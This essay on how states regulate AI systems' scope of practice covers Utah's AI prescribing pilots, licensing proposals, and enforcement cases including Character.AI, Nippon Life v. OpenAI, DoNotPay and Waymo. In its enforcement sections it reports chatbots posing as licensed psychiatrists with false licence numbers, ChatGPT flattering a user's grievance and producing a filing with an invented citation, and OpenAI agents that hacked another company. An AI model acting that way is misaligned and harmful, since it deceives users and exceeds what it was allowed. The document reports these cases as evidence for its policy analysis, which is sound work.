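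The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal and that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. The division also reminded the board of its advisory role and criticized the 11 of 14 members who signed the letter for not acting in a public meeting.

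The state had the better argument about immediate danger. While a physician approves each renewal, suspension would protect patients only from that physician's mistakes. But this argument covers only the first phase, and the board was objecting to where the programme was heading. The state answered that the system would have to be proven before later phases began, but the agreement doesn't define how.

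The board's claim about refills is truer of good practice than of ordinary practice, because many clinics renew prescriptions from a queue. Its members also belong to professions whose work the system would take over, as is common in disputes over scope. Even so, the complaint about consultation was justified, because a state that wants a board's expertise should ask for it before the first patient uses the system.

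The state conceded much of this in practice. It set up a working group with the board and asked for help with about 40 new proposals. Future applicants must also pass review by outside evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says that before signing, a company provides the office with a demonstration version to attack and a list of the test cases from the company's own attacks.

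### Changes to Doctronic's terms

The office's May 2026 memorandum proposed several changes to the pilot, the most important of which concerned medical records. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or hold a free video appointment first. It rejected this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and these adults may most need an easier way to renew. It recommended instead that the system encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

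This compromise is defensible for a low-risk drug. For drugs where a missing test could be dangerous, the office proposed stricter limits. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. She would also need to see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. A patient on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules resemble the conditions that legislatures attach to a nurse's prescribing, and they are much easier to audit than a general complexity threshold.

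The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the memorandum also revealed that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now prohibits participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI.

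Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticized the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability, according to TechTarget. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. The state's slides now list her as an adviser on health care AI.

Doctronic's agreement does little to prevent scope creep. The office's director can approve amendments to the safety plan in writing after consulting the Division, without a vote by the medical board. The plan also provides for regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in the system's training, but it doesn't require the company to restart the count of reviewed cases after an update. If Doctronic replaced its main model after 240 patients, it would need only ten more to complete the first phase, and the 250 cases would provide very little evidence about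 the new model, which would then operate without prior approval.

### Acne treatment and pelvic floor therapy

Renewing a prescription relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis. In autumn 2026 Utah went further and authorized systems that assess patients and start treatment themselves. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state's three newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

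Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels for acne to adults. It works from photographs of the face and structured questions, and the company says it can only choose among treatments approved in advance. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Utah has thus allowed a more demanding act but restricted it to a mild condition and low-risk drugs, which is a sensible way to widen a scope.

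*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves prescriptions before the system issues them. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system has issued them. After that, a sample is reviewed weekly. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The office's own description is stricter in some respects. It requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. A lower agreement rate than Legion's is reasonable because doctors may well disagree about which cream to try, and a poor choice usually does little lasting harm.

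The requirement of no missed hard stops is a weak test if few patients should have triggered one. If only ten of 500 patients were pregnant and the system stopped all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of pregnant patients in the long run, at 95% confidence. The company could test this much better by running hundreds of simulated cases that each contain a reason to stop.

Two other pilots had not begun by early October. August AI would authorize routine renewals, much like Doctronic. Expect Fitness would assess adult women for pelvic floor problems and design their exercise plans, work that a physical therapist normally does.

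Starting treatment also raises harder questions of federal law, which Utah's agreement can't settle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether software may issue a first prescription at all.

### The end of the first term

Doctronic's 12 months began with the last signature, on 24 October 2025, and ended in late October 2026. The system didn't go live until December 2025, which left only about ten months of operation for gathering evidence.

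The agreement lets the company request one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's FAQ mentions up to two. The FAQ also says that the office must decide on any continuation and that renewal isn't automatic. In late November, the Utah Department of Commerce listed press releases about new pilots and outside evaluators, but none about whether Doctronic's pilot would continue.

If the office didn't grant an extension, the ordinary rule came back into force and the system could no longer authorize renewals. A pharmacist who received a renewal from the system in November would have needed to know whether the office had granted the extension. States normally let anyone look up whether a doctor's licence is current, and Utah does publish a list of authorized pilots with their terms. When a permission lapses by default, Utah should announce whether it was extended as prominently as it announced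 the launch.

### Licensing a system, a company or a function

Temporary contracts can't regulate AI in medicine forever, and Utah's slides for the medical board list several possible replacements. One would treat AI somewhat like a physician. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would enforce the rules afterwards.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues made a similar proposal in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025. They argued for licensing the AI system itself, with examinations and a supervised residency. In a separate article that TechTarget describes, Bressman argued that health care needs common standards for deciding when AI tools are ready to practise, as it has for doctors.

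A common examination would let states compare systems, which Utah's separately negotiated agreements make difficult. But examinations work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how a blood thinner works can usually tell that a patient on the phone is confused. A model can score very well on written questions and still fail at something simple, such as reading a blurred label. Supervised practice is therefore the more useful part of the proposal. Updates are a further difficulty, because a company can replace most of a system overnight after it qualifies, whereas a doctor remains the same person.

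The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model act that would license the company instead. The act would grant permissions by medical condition and degree of autonomy. Utah's pilots would fit this scheme fairly well, since Nolla could hold a permission for mild acne without gaining one for severe acne. Unlike software, a company can also carry insurance, answer a complaint and pay damages. But a good record with one product could earn the company trust for another that nobody has tested.

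A framework that the American Medical Association issued in October 2026 uses a single function as the unit of approval. This is the closest of the three to a traditional scope of practice, and it simplifies testing because reviewers can examine the exact act the system will perform. It also suits doctors, who would keep every function not approved for AI. The main drawback is the number of approvals required. Utah has about 40 proposals waiting and has already asked for help evaluating them. Functions can also fail in combination, for instance if one approved tool takes a patient's history and another relies on it to renew her drugs.

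A state could use parts of all three proposals, because they answer different questions. The function is the best unit for deciding what to permit, and the company is the best one to hold liable, but the evidence applies to a particular version of the system. Utah's agreements already name the company, the product and the permitted tasks. Naming the version too, and requiring a new round of physician review after any substantial change, would fix the most serious weakness in Doctronic's three phases.

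## Detecting and punishing practice outside the scope

Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic at any time, but someone first has to notice that the system has gone beyond what the agreement allows. Licensing boards face the same problem with pharmacists and nurses. They mostly wait for complaints, and nobody has a reason to complain about an act outside a practitioner's scope if it does no harm.

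### One complaint to a pharmacy board

Suppose a pharmacist in California lowers a patient's dose of blood-pressure medication from 10 milligrams to 5 without calling the physician who prescribed it. The patient feels fine. Two months later, the physician sees the wrong strength in the pharmacy's records and complains to the California State Board of Pharmacy.

The Board's staff check whether the complaint describes something the Board regulates. Rudeness usually doesn't qualify, but an unauthorized change to a prescription does. An inspector then collects the prescription, the dispensing record and the pharmacist's explanation. This case is easy to prove because it depends only on whether the pharmacist obtained the prescriber's consent.

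For one harmless change, the Board would probably issue a warning or a fine. If the inspector found a pattern of such changes, the state Attorney General's office could file a formal accusation on the Board's behalf. Many of these cases settle, often with probation. Otherwise an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, which the Board can adopt or replace with its own. The most serious sanctions are suspension and loss of the licence. Because the pharmacist could lose her livelihood, the Board needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. She can ask a court to review the Board's decision.

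All this can take years, and she can usually keep dispensing in the meantime. If she seems dangerous, the Board can ask a judge to suspend her before the full hearing.

### How often boards discipline

In a typical year, state medical boards discipline only a few of every thousand American physicians for misconduct of any kind. This means either that most physicians behave well or that boards miss a lot of misconduct.

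In *The Licensing Racket*, a 2025 book that draws on hundreds of hours of interviews, the law professor Rebecca Allensworth argues that licensing boards miss a lot of misconduct. She describes boards that shield insiders from competition and lack the resources to investigate serious cases. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* quotes her complaint that board members are "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues".

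Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025) reports a finding that boards go after people working without a licence about ten times as often as they act on a consumer complaint. This suggests that boards protect their members' incomes, but some of the gap is probably because unlicensed work is easier to prove. An inspector can establish in minutes that a barber has no licence, while proving that a surgeon is incompetent takes records, experts and a hearing.

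The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), a book extract, follows Michael LaPaglia, a doctor in Tennessee. In 2014 the state's medical board put him on probation over charges that he had dealt prescription drugs from his home. Probation kept him from mainstream medical work, and in 2019 he was at another disciplinary hearing. Disciplined professionals often end up serving people who are poor, in prison or addicted. A sanction that leaves the licence in place can therefore move the risk to the patients with the fewest alternatives.

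Boards have a reasonable defence. They have small staffs and a heavy burden of proof, and they can use only the powers the legislature gave them. Fellow professionals can judge technical work better than outsiders can, and removing a town's only doctor also harms patients.

This defence explains slow investigations better than it explains why physicians should decide the penalty. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) compares discipline in one American state with discipline in the United Kingdom, where a separate tribunal hears serious cases against doctors. It finds the British outcomes harsher and more appropriate. One state is a small sample, but the result supports letting outsiders decide the penalty after experts have explained the medicine. Physicians dominate nearly every medical board among the 1,790 state licensing boards Allensworth has identified.

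### How rarely states pursue unauthorized legal practice

States can't revoke the licence of someone who doesn't have one, so they use warnings, injunctions and criminal charges. In *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, Rhode and Ricca (2014) surveyed the officials who enforce bans on the unauthorized practice of law. They received responses from 42 states and Washington, D.C., though not everyone answered every question.

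| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Complaints received each year | Ten or fewer in 22% of jurisdictions; more than 100 in 16% |
| Cases that reach formal court proceedings each year | Ten or fewer in 88% |
| Who complains | Lawyers make at least half the complaints in 42% |
| Does unauthorized practice threaten the public? | 84% said yes |
| Any serious injury in the past year? | 69% could not recall one |

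Most officials believed that unlicensed help was dangerous but couldn't name a recent victim. Nearly all the injuries they did recall involved immigration fraud, in which a client typically pays a large sum for work that is never done. These cases are a good reason to enforce the law against people who defraud immigrants, but a weak reason to pursue someone who helps with simple forms. They also don't show that other unlicensed help is safe. An official in Missouri admitted not knowing how often such work goes wrong or right.

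Nine jurisdictions told the American Bar Association in a 2012 survey that their enforcement was inactive or nonexistent.

The enforcers' best argument is that they don't write the law. The deputy counsel of North Carolina's bar told Rhode and Ricca that the legislature had made unlicensed legal advice a crime, and that policy was not the agency's job. An agency that ignored the statute would be taking over the legislature's role. But every agency has to choose which cases to pursue, and an Oklahoma investigator described trying to focus on those where the public was harmed.

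The small number of court cases also understates the effect of these laws. Nearly half of the officials reported that they settle most cases informally, typically with a warning or a letter demanding that the person stop. As a student intern in New Haven in the 1970s, Rhode saw how well a threat can work. A legal aid office prepared a do-it-yourself divorce kit because lawyers charged what would now be $2,000 to $3,000 for three forms and a hearing that lasted about four minutes. The office gave up after local bar officials threatened to bring charges, so no court decided whether the kit would harm anyone.

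### Pharmacists, hospitals and courts as gatekeepers

Many limits hold because a practitioner needs someone else's cooperation to complete the act. A nurse without authority to prescribe can write a prescription for amlodipine, but a pharmacist will refuse to fill it. For controlled drugs, federal rules make the pharmacist share responsibility for checking that a prescription is legitimate, so she risks her own licence if she doesn't check.

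Hospitals draw much finer limits than the law does, because they grant privileges procedure by procedure. A hospital might let a surgeon remove gallbladders but not operate on spines, depending on her training and how many operations of each kind she has done recently. Staff can check her privileges before they book the operating theatre. The hospital has a strong reason to enforce these limits because injured patients can sue it.

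Hospitals can also fail badly. The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch maimed patients at several Texas hospitals. One let him resign, and he then obtained privileges at another. The state's medical board suspended him in 2013, and a jury later convicted him of a crime that carried a life sentence. Vanderbilt Law School lists this case among the failures of medical boards, but the hospitals also failed, because letting a dangerous surgeon leave quietly protects only a hospital's own patients.

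Courts can refuse documents signed by someone without a license. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), which Kalish recounts, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it for a party. Today a clerk can look up the name under a signature to check whether the signer is licensed.

Health insurers can refuse to pay for a service outside the provider's scope, and malpractice policies often exclude such work. A clinic owner therefore has a financial reason to keep staff within their scopes even if no inspector ever visits.

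Malpractice suits are less useful for this purpose because they mostly enforce the standard of care, and a patient has to show that poor care injured her. If the pharmacist's unauthorized 5-milligram dose works well, the patient has no claim. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not in itself prove negligence, though the legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medical practice.

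Gatekeepers probably prevent far more unauthorized acts than boards punish, though nobody can count the prescriptions that people never wrote because no pharmacist would fill them. A pharmacist in Utah can also send any renewal by Doctronic's AI back to a physician, and a permission check in software can block an act in much the same way. But no pharmacist or clerk stands between a chatbot and someone who asks it for advice, so enforcement against chatbots mostly happens after the conversation.

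### Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. Users have made more than 18 million. One of these, "Emilie", had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by April 2026.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg tested an AI character. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him a false licence number.

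On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania asked the Commonwealth Court for an injunction. It argues that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor when talking to the public. The state's Medical Practice Act lets it seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured, so it avoids the main difficulty of a malpractice suit. The case appears to be pending.

The false licence number is the strongest part of the complaint. Character.AI can argue that its characters are fiction and that users don't take their claims literally, but that argument is weaker once a user asks directly about a licence and receives a specific number. However, an order that only stopped false claims about licences would still allow the rest of the conversation, including the offer to assess someone for depression.

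The suit did not quickly change the industry. In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other websites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. The reporter had written some of the doctors' descriptions himself, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter such claims. But it suggests that a regulator who tests one product at a time will struggle to keep up.

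### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer, Nippon Life, in January 2024. Kalish summarizes what Nippon alleges happened next. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it agreed that she had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one filing that cited a made-up source.

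Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, claiming that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practised law without a licence. The last claim relies on a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed individuals. Kalish notes that Illinois's 1917 ban on corporate legal services seems to fit better, but Nippon didn't plead it.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also argues that software that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon responds that the intent was OpenAI's, since OpenAI trained the model and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

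This dispute over intent matters for the settlement and abuse-of-process claims, but it should matter much less for unauthorized practice, because licensing laws generally apply even to people who mean well. The pastor in *Upsolve v. James* wanted only to help his neighbours. OpenAI's better argument against the unauthorized-practice claim is that Dela Torre was representing herself, as the law allows, and used a tool to do it.

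The case also shows a gap in how courts screen filings. The Illinois court in 1841 could reject a brief because the wrong person had signed it, but Dela Torre was allowed to sign her own filings, so a clerk who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Judges can still punish litigants for invented citations or repeated meritless motions, but by then the other side has paid lawyers to answer them.

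As of 9 October 2026 the case was still pending, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it.

### The FTC's order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", which offered to generate legal documents and help customers sue. In early 2023 the company planned to guide a defendant through a hearing in a California traffic court. Bloomberg Law's *DoNotPay Lawsuits* reports that DoNotPay dropped the plan after bar officials threatened prosecution.

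The Federal Trade Commission instead pursued DoNotPay for deceptive advertising. Its September 2024 complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not hired lawyers to check it. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved by five votes to none, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

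Ferguson (2024) stressed in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency does not enforce licensing laws. He doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against software that gave accurate advice, or against a weaker product that its maker described honestly.

The FTC's order addresses a real harm, because a customer who believes she has bought a lawyer's work may not hire a lawyer when she needs one. It also lets the product improve. But like the state laws that regulate only what companies claim about AI therapy, it allows a company to give poor advice as long as it doesn't overstate what its product can do. One advocacy group asked for audits before and after release, but the FTC (2025) declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

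Private suits had less success. The Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) notes that a court dismissed an Illinois law firm's suit against DoNotPay for unauthorized practice. The firm had not shown that it lost any clients because of DoNotPay.

The FTC's order appears to remain in force, but such orders may not last. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

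### California's freeway bar on Waymo

Driverless cars already have something close to a scope of practice, called an operational design domain. This is the set of roads and conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the types of road and the areas in the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for Waymo's robotaxis in November 2025.

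On 11 November 2026 the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permits. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV still found an "imminent hazard" because these zones contain workers and equipment.

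Waymo had already tried to fix this problem with a software update, recalling nearly 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). It resumed freeway rides in late July. The cars may not return to California freeways until Waymo provides evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV had announced no change by early December.

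The boundary was sensible because a car's map shows whether a road is a freeway, so the car can obey the new limit even if it can't recognize a row of cones. A rule to avoid construction zones would have relied on the ability that had failed. The order also left the service in place on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, though California's order didn't require it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered them. Proving that the cars are ready will take a lot of testing, because even after 300 test closures without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for Utah's 250 renewals.

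### Which sanctions work on software

A pharmacist knows she could lose her career if she changes a dose without permission, but a model has no career or income to lose. Punishment changes what a model does only if someone retrains it, restricts it or turns it off, so deterrence has to target the company.

| Sanction | Effect on a practitioner | Effect with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Hurts her directly | Deters the company if the fine exceeds its gain |
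| Probation | Someone reviews her work | Someone reviews its output, as physicians do in Utah's first phase |
| Retraining | Improves one person | Can improve every copy, but needs fresh tests |
| Suspension | Stops one person | Stops every copy the company controls |
| Loss of licence | Usually ends a career | The company may return with another product |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. If each violation earns a company $50 and regulators catch one in 100, the fine for each violation caught has to exceed $5,000 to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Fines for AI products have been small by this measure. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users and charges $9.99 a month for its premium plan, so a penalty the size of DoNotPay's would equal what about 1,600 subscribers pay in a year. Damages from lawsuits could eventually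 matter more than fines. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man's suit alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

A state can also require a named professional to answer for the system, as England's regulator did with Garfield's solicitors. That way, there is again a person who fears losing their livelihood. But if that person supervises the system only on paper, they mainly give the company someone to blame.

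Suspension gives regulators more power over software than over people. A board can stop a pharmacist who exceeds her scope, but it learns little about other pharmacists from her case. Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a single order can stop them all. Similarly, emergency officials in California can direct a company to clear its driverless cars from an area within two minutes, under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

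The same reach makes a mistaken suspension more harmful. If a regulator suspends one pharmacist, her patients can go to a colleague, but suspending a system that renews prescriptions for a whole state could leave thousands of people without their drugs in the same week. A regulator should therefore require a backup, such as physicians who can take over the queue, before it lets many people depend on the system. Suspension also works only if the company controls the copies. An order to a developer won't turn off copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

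## Deciding disputes over who may do what

Inspectors and courts can enforce a limit on practice only after someone has set it, and professions often disagree about where it should be. A turf dispute is a conflict between professions, or between a profession and newcomers, over who may perform an act.

Much of the fighting over scope of practice is about money. If nurse practitioners are allowed to treat patients without supervision, physicians can lose supervision fees and some of their patients. Legislators usually hear more from physicians than from patients, because each physician has a lot at stake and each patient would save only a little. Nurses' associations, which lobby on the other side, also have their own incomes in mind.

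But many people in these disputes sincerely believe they are protecting patients. A hospital specialist meets the patients a nurse misdiagnosed, but not the many others the nurse treated well or those who saw nobody because the nearest physician had no appointments.

Nearly everyone who understands the work also earns money from it, so motive is a poor way to tell an argument about safety from one that protects income. A better test is whether the people making the argument identify a particular harm, compare how often it happens under each kind of practitioner, and support a rule that would reduce it. Utah's proposed blood test for patients who renew chlorthalidone fits the danger it addresses, unlike a rule that makes a nurse pay a physician who never reads a chart. Another test is what evidence would change the profession's position. An association that opposes every wider scope, whatever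 the task, probably isn't responding to evidence about safety.

### Legislatures, sunrise reviews and boards

Legislatures settle most of these disputes because they write the practice acts. The American Medical Association runs a partnership that funds state medical societies' campaigns against expanding other professions' scope of practice. Legislators answer to voters, which is a good reason to let them decide, but they often choose whatever number both sides can accept, as Utah's legislature did with nursing hours.

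Some states first ask an agency for a "sunrise" review. In Washington State, legislators can refer a proposal to license a new health profession, or to widen an existing one, to the Department of Health. The applicants must explain what problem the change would solve and how it would protect the public. The department takes comments from supporters and opponents, then publishes a recommendation. Its staff have no income at stake, but most of their information comes from people who do. The legislature can ignore the recommendation.

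Licensing boards decide smaller disputes when they interpret their own statutes. Allensworth, the critic of licensing boards, described one to Marketplace in *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). A Tennessee programmer sold schools and hospitals software that recognized the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state's board of alarm installers decided that he was installing alarms without a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and he said the delay effectively ended his business. Allensworth explains the decision by saying that board members are experts in their profession but not in the effects of regulation.

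Someone who loses before a board can go to court and can sometimes argue that the board broke competition law. The leading case arose from a dispute over teeth whitening.

### North Carolina's dentists and the whitening kiosks

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Around 2003, non-dentists started offering the service in malls, salons and spas. They used peroxide, as dentists did, and charged much less. Commissioner Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, describes the complaints that followed. Almost all came from dentists, many of whom earned money from whitening. Many of the complaints mentioned the newcomers' low prices, and very few mentioned any harm to a customer.

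The complaints went to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. The other two, a dental hygienist and a consumer, took no part in the whitening investigations.

From 2006 the Board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many had headings that made them look like official orders, and some warned that the recipient was committing a crime. From 2007 the Board often sent the letters without investigating. It also asked mall operators not to rent space to whitening kiosks, which later closed, and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons.

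The Board had no power to order anyone to stop, but it could have asked a court for an injunction or referred cases to a prosecutor. It had a respectable legal argument, because the dental statute covers anyone who "removes stains" from teeth, though it doesn't mention whitening. The Board sent letters instead, so it didn't have to persuade a judge.

The FTC filed a complaint in 2010 and found that the Board had illegally excluded competitors. It rejected the Board's safety defence, citing considerable evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The Board replied that, as a state agency, it was immune from federal competition law. States do have this immunity, because the Supreme Court held in 1943 that Congress had not meant to stop them from limiting competition themselves.

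In February 2015 the Court ruled against the Board by six votes to three. Under the Court's opinion (on FindLaw), a board controlled by "active market participants" in the occupation can claim the immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and must not work in the market. The state must also have used its power to supervise in practice. North Carolina had not supervised the whitening campaign, and its officials may not have known about it.

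Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his dissent that states have put practitioners on these boards since the 1800s because practitioners understand the work. Accountants on a dental board would be less tempted to protect dentists' incomes, but they would know little about dentistry. Alito added that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, and that counting practitioners on a board is a crude test for capture.

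The test is crude, but the ruling doesn't force a state to replace the dentists who regulate dentistry with non-dentists. Dentists can still judge the dental questions if an official outside the profession then decides whether the restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This seems better than leaving both judgments to the dentists.

### What changed afterwards

The ruling left open how many practitioners it takes to control a board. FTC staff guidance (2015) gives the example of a board with four outsiders and three electricians, where a new rule needs five votes. The outsiders can't pass a rule without an electrician, so the electricians control the board's rules even though they are a minority. The guidance adds that a board avoids the problem if it only gives advice. *Navigating the Terrain of Antitrust Oversight and State Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that critics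 worried the guidance intruded on state sovereignty.

Some states added supervision of licensing boards. In 2017 Mississippi created a commission to review the rules that boards propose. The Institute for Justice (2017), which campaigns against licensing, called the reform a "watershed moment". The commission consists of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state, and since 2020 it has also been able to review older rules, the Star Herald reports. Such a commission could still miss a campaign like North Carolina's, where the dentists' letters bypassed an existing rules commission because they weren't formal rules.

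Lawsuits also became more threatening. According to Mondaq, a federal court refused to dismiss Teladoc's challenge to the Texas Medical Board's limits on telemedicine. Teladoc dropped the case in 2017 after the legislature relaxed the limits.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compares dental boards before the ruling with those about ten years later. No state had reduced practitioners' share of the seats, which averaged around 85%. The ruling allows such boards and only removes their automatic immunity, so the foundation is wrong to say that almost all of them violate the Court's standards. But the count does suggest that the threat of lawsuits has done little to change who sits on the boards.

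### Trials of nurse practitioners

A competition-law case can show that a board excluded rivals for the wrong reasons, but not whether those rivals were good at the work. Researchers have tested this directly for nurse practitioners.

The best-known trial is *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, by Mary Mundinger and colleagues (2000). They randomly assigned 1,316 adults in New York who had no regular source of care, recruited mostly after emergency or urgent visits, to nurse practitioners (806) or physicians (510). The nurse practitioners had the same authority and responsibilities as the physicians. After six months, the two groups reported similar health. Test results for patients with diabetes or asthma did not differ significantly. Among patients with high blood pressure, diastolic pressure averaged 82 mm Hg in the nurse practitioners' group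 and 85 in the physicians'.

Mundinger was dean of Columbia's nursing school, so she had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes that less worrying. The trial's size is a bigger limitation. If nurses missed a dangerous diagnosis in two patients per thousand and physicians in one, the trial could not have detected the difference, because we would expect fewer than two such cases among the nurses' patients and fewer than one among the physicians'.

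Combining trials helps settle disputes over who may do what. The Cochrane review *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant et al., 2018) examined 18 randomized trials, nearly all from rich countries. Compared with doctors' patients, nurses' patients probably had slightly better blood pressure and were slightly more satisfied, and nurses' consultations probably lasted longer. Fewer of the nurses' patients died, but the estimate ranged from 43% fewer deaths to 3% more. The effect on costs was uncertain.

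A Cochrane review by Butler and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison of nurse-led and doctor-led care to hospitals. It covered 82 randomized studies with more than 28,000 patients in 20 countries and found little or no difference in deaths or safety incidents. Many of the studies were in specialties such as diabetes, cancer and heart disease, where patients often already have a diagnosis.

### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

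David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) found a different result in *The Productivity of Professions*. They studied 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which allowed nurse practitioners to work without a physician's supervision. Sicker patients tend to see physicians, so a simple comparison would have been biased in favor of the nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen instead used the staff rota, because patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

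Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days than those who saw a physician. The extra care cost more than the department saved by paying nurse practitioners less. This is strong evidence against the claim that the two professions are interchangeable everywhere, though it depends on the assumption that having more nurse practitioners on duty doesn't affect patients in some other way.

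Chan and Chen also found that productivity varied more within each profession than between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Assigning work by licence alone would therefore often mean choosing the less productive person.

Nurse practitioners did better in the same health system's primary care clinics. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Outcomes of primary care delivery by nurse practitioners*, followed about 800,000 veterans whose physician had left. Those reassigned to a nurse practitioner had fewer hospital admissions than those reassigned to another physician, with similar costs and clinical outcomes.

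The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that the tasks differed. A patient with high blood pressure returns every few months, so the nurse can correct a poor choice at the next visit. Good guidelines exist, and a longer conversation may well persuade the patient to take the pills. Someone with stomach pain in an emergency department has no diagnosis yet. Long training in rare and serious disease matters more there, because the clinician has to decide quickly which of many possible causes to rule out and may never see the patient again.

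Studies also measure different things. One that tracks satisfaction and blood pressure will show little about missed diagnoses, and one that tracks preventable admissions will show little about whether patients felt able to ask questions. Nurses who volunteer for a trial may also be better than average.

None of these studies compares care from a nurse with no care at all, which is sometimes the real choice. Research on prices comes closer to that comparison. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims to compare states as their laws changed. Stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign of an effect on infant deaths. Infant deaths are a crude measure of check-up quality, so the study is better evidence about prices than about safety.

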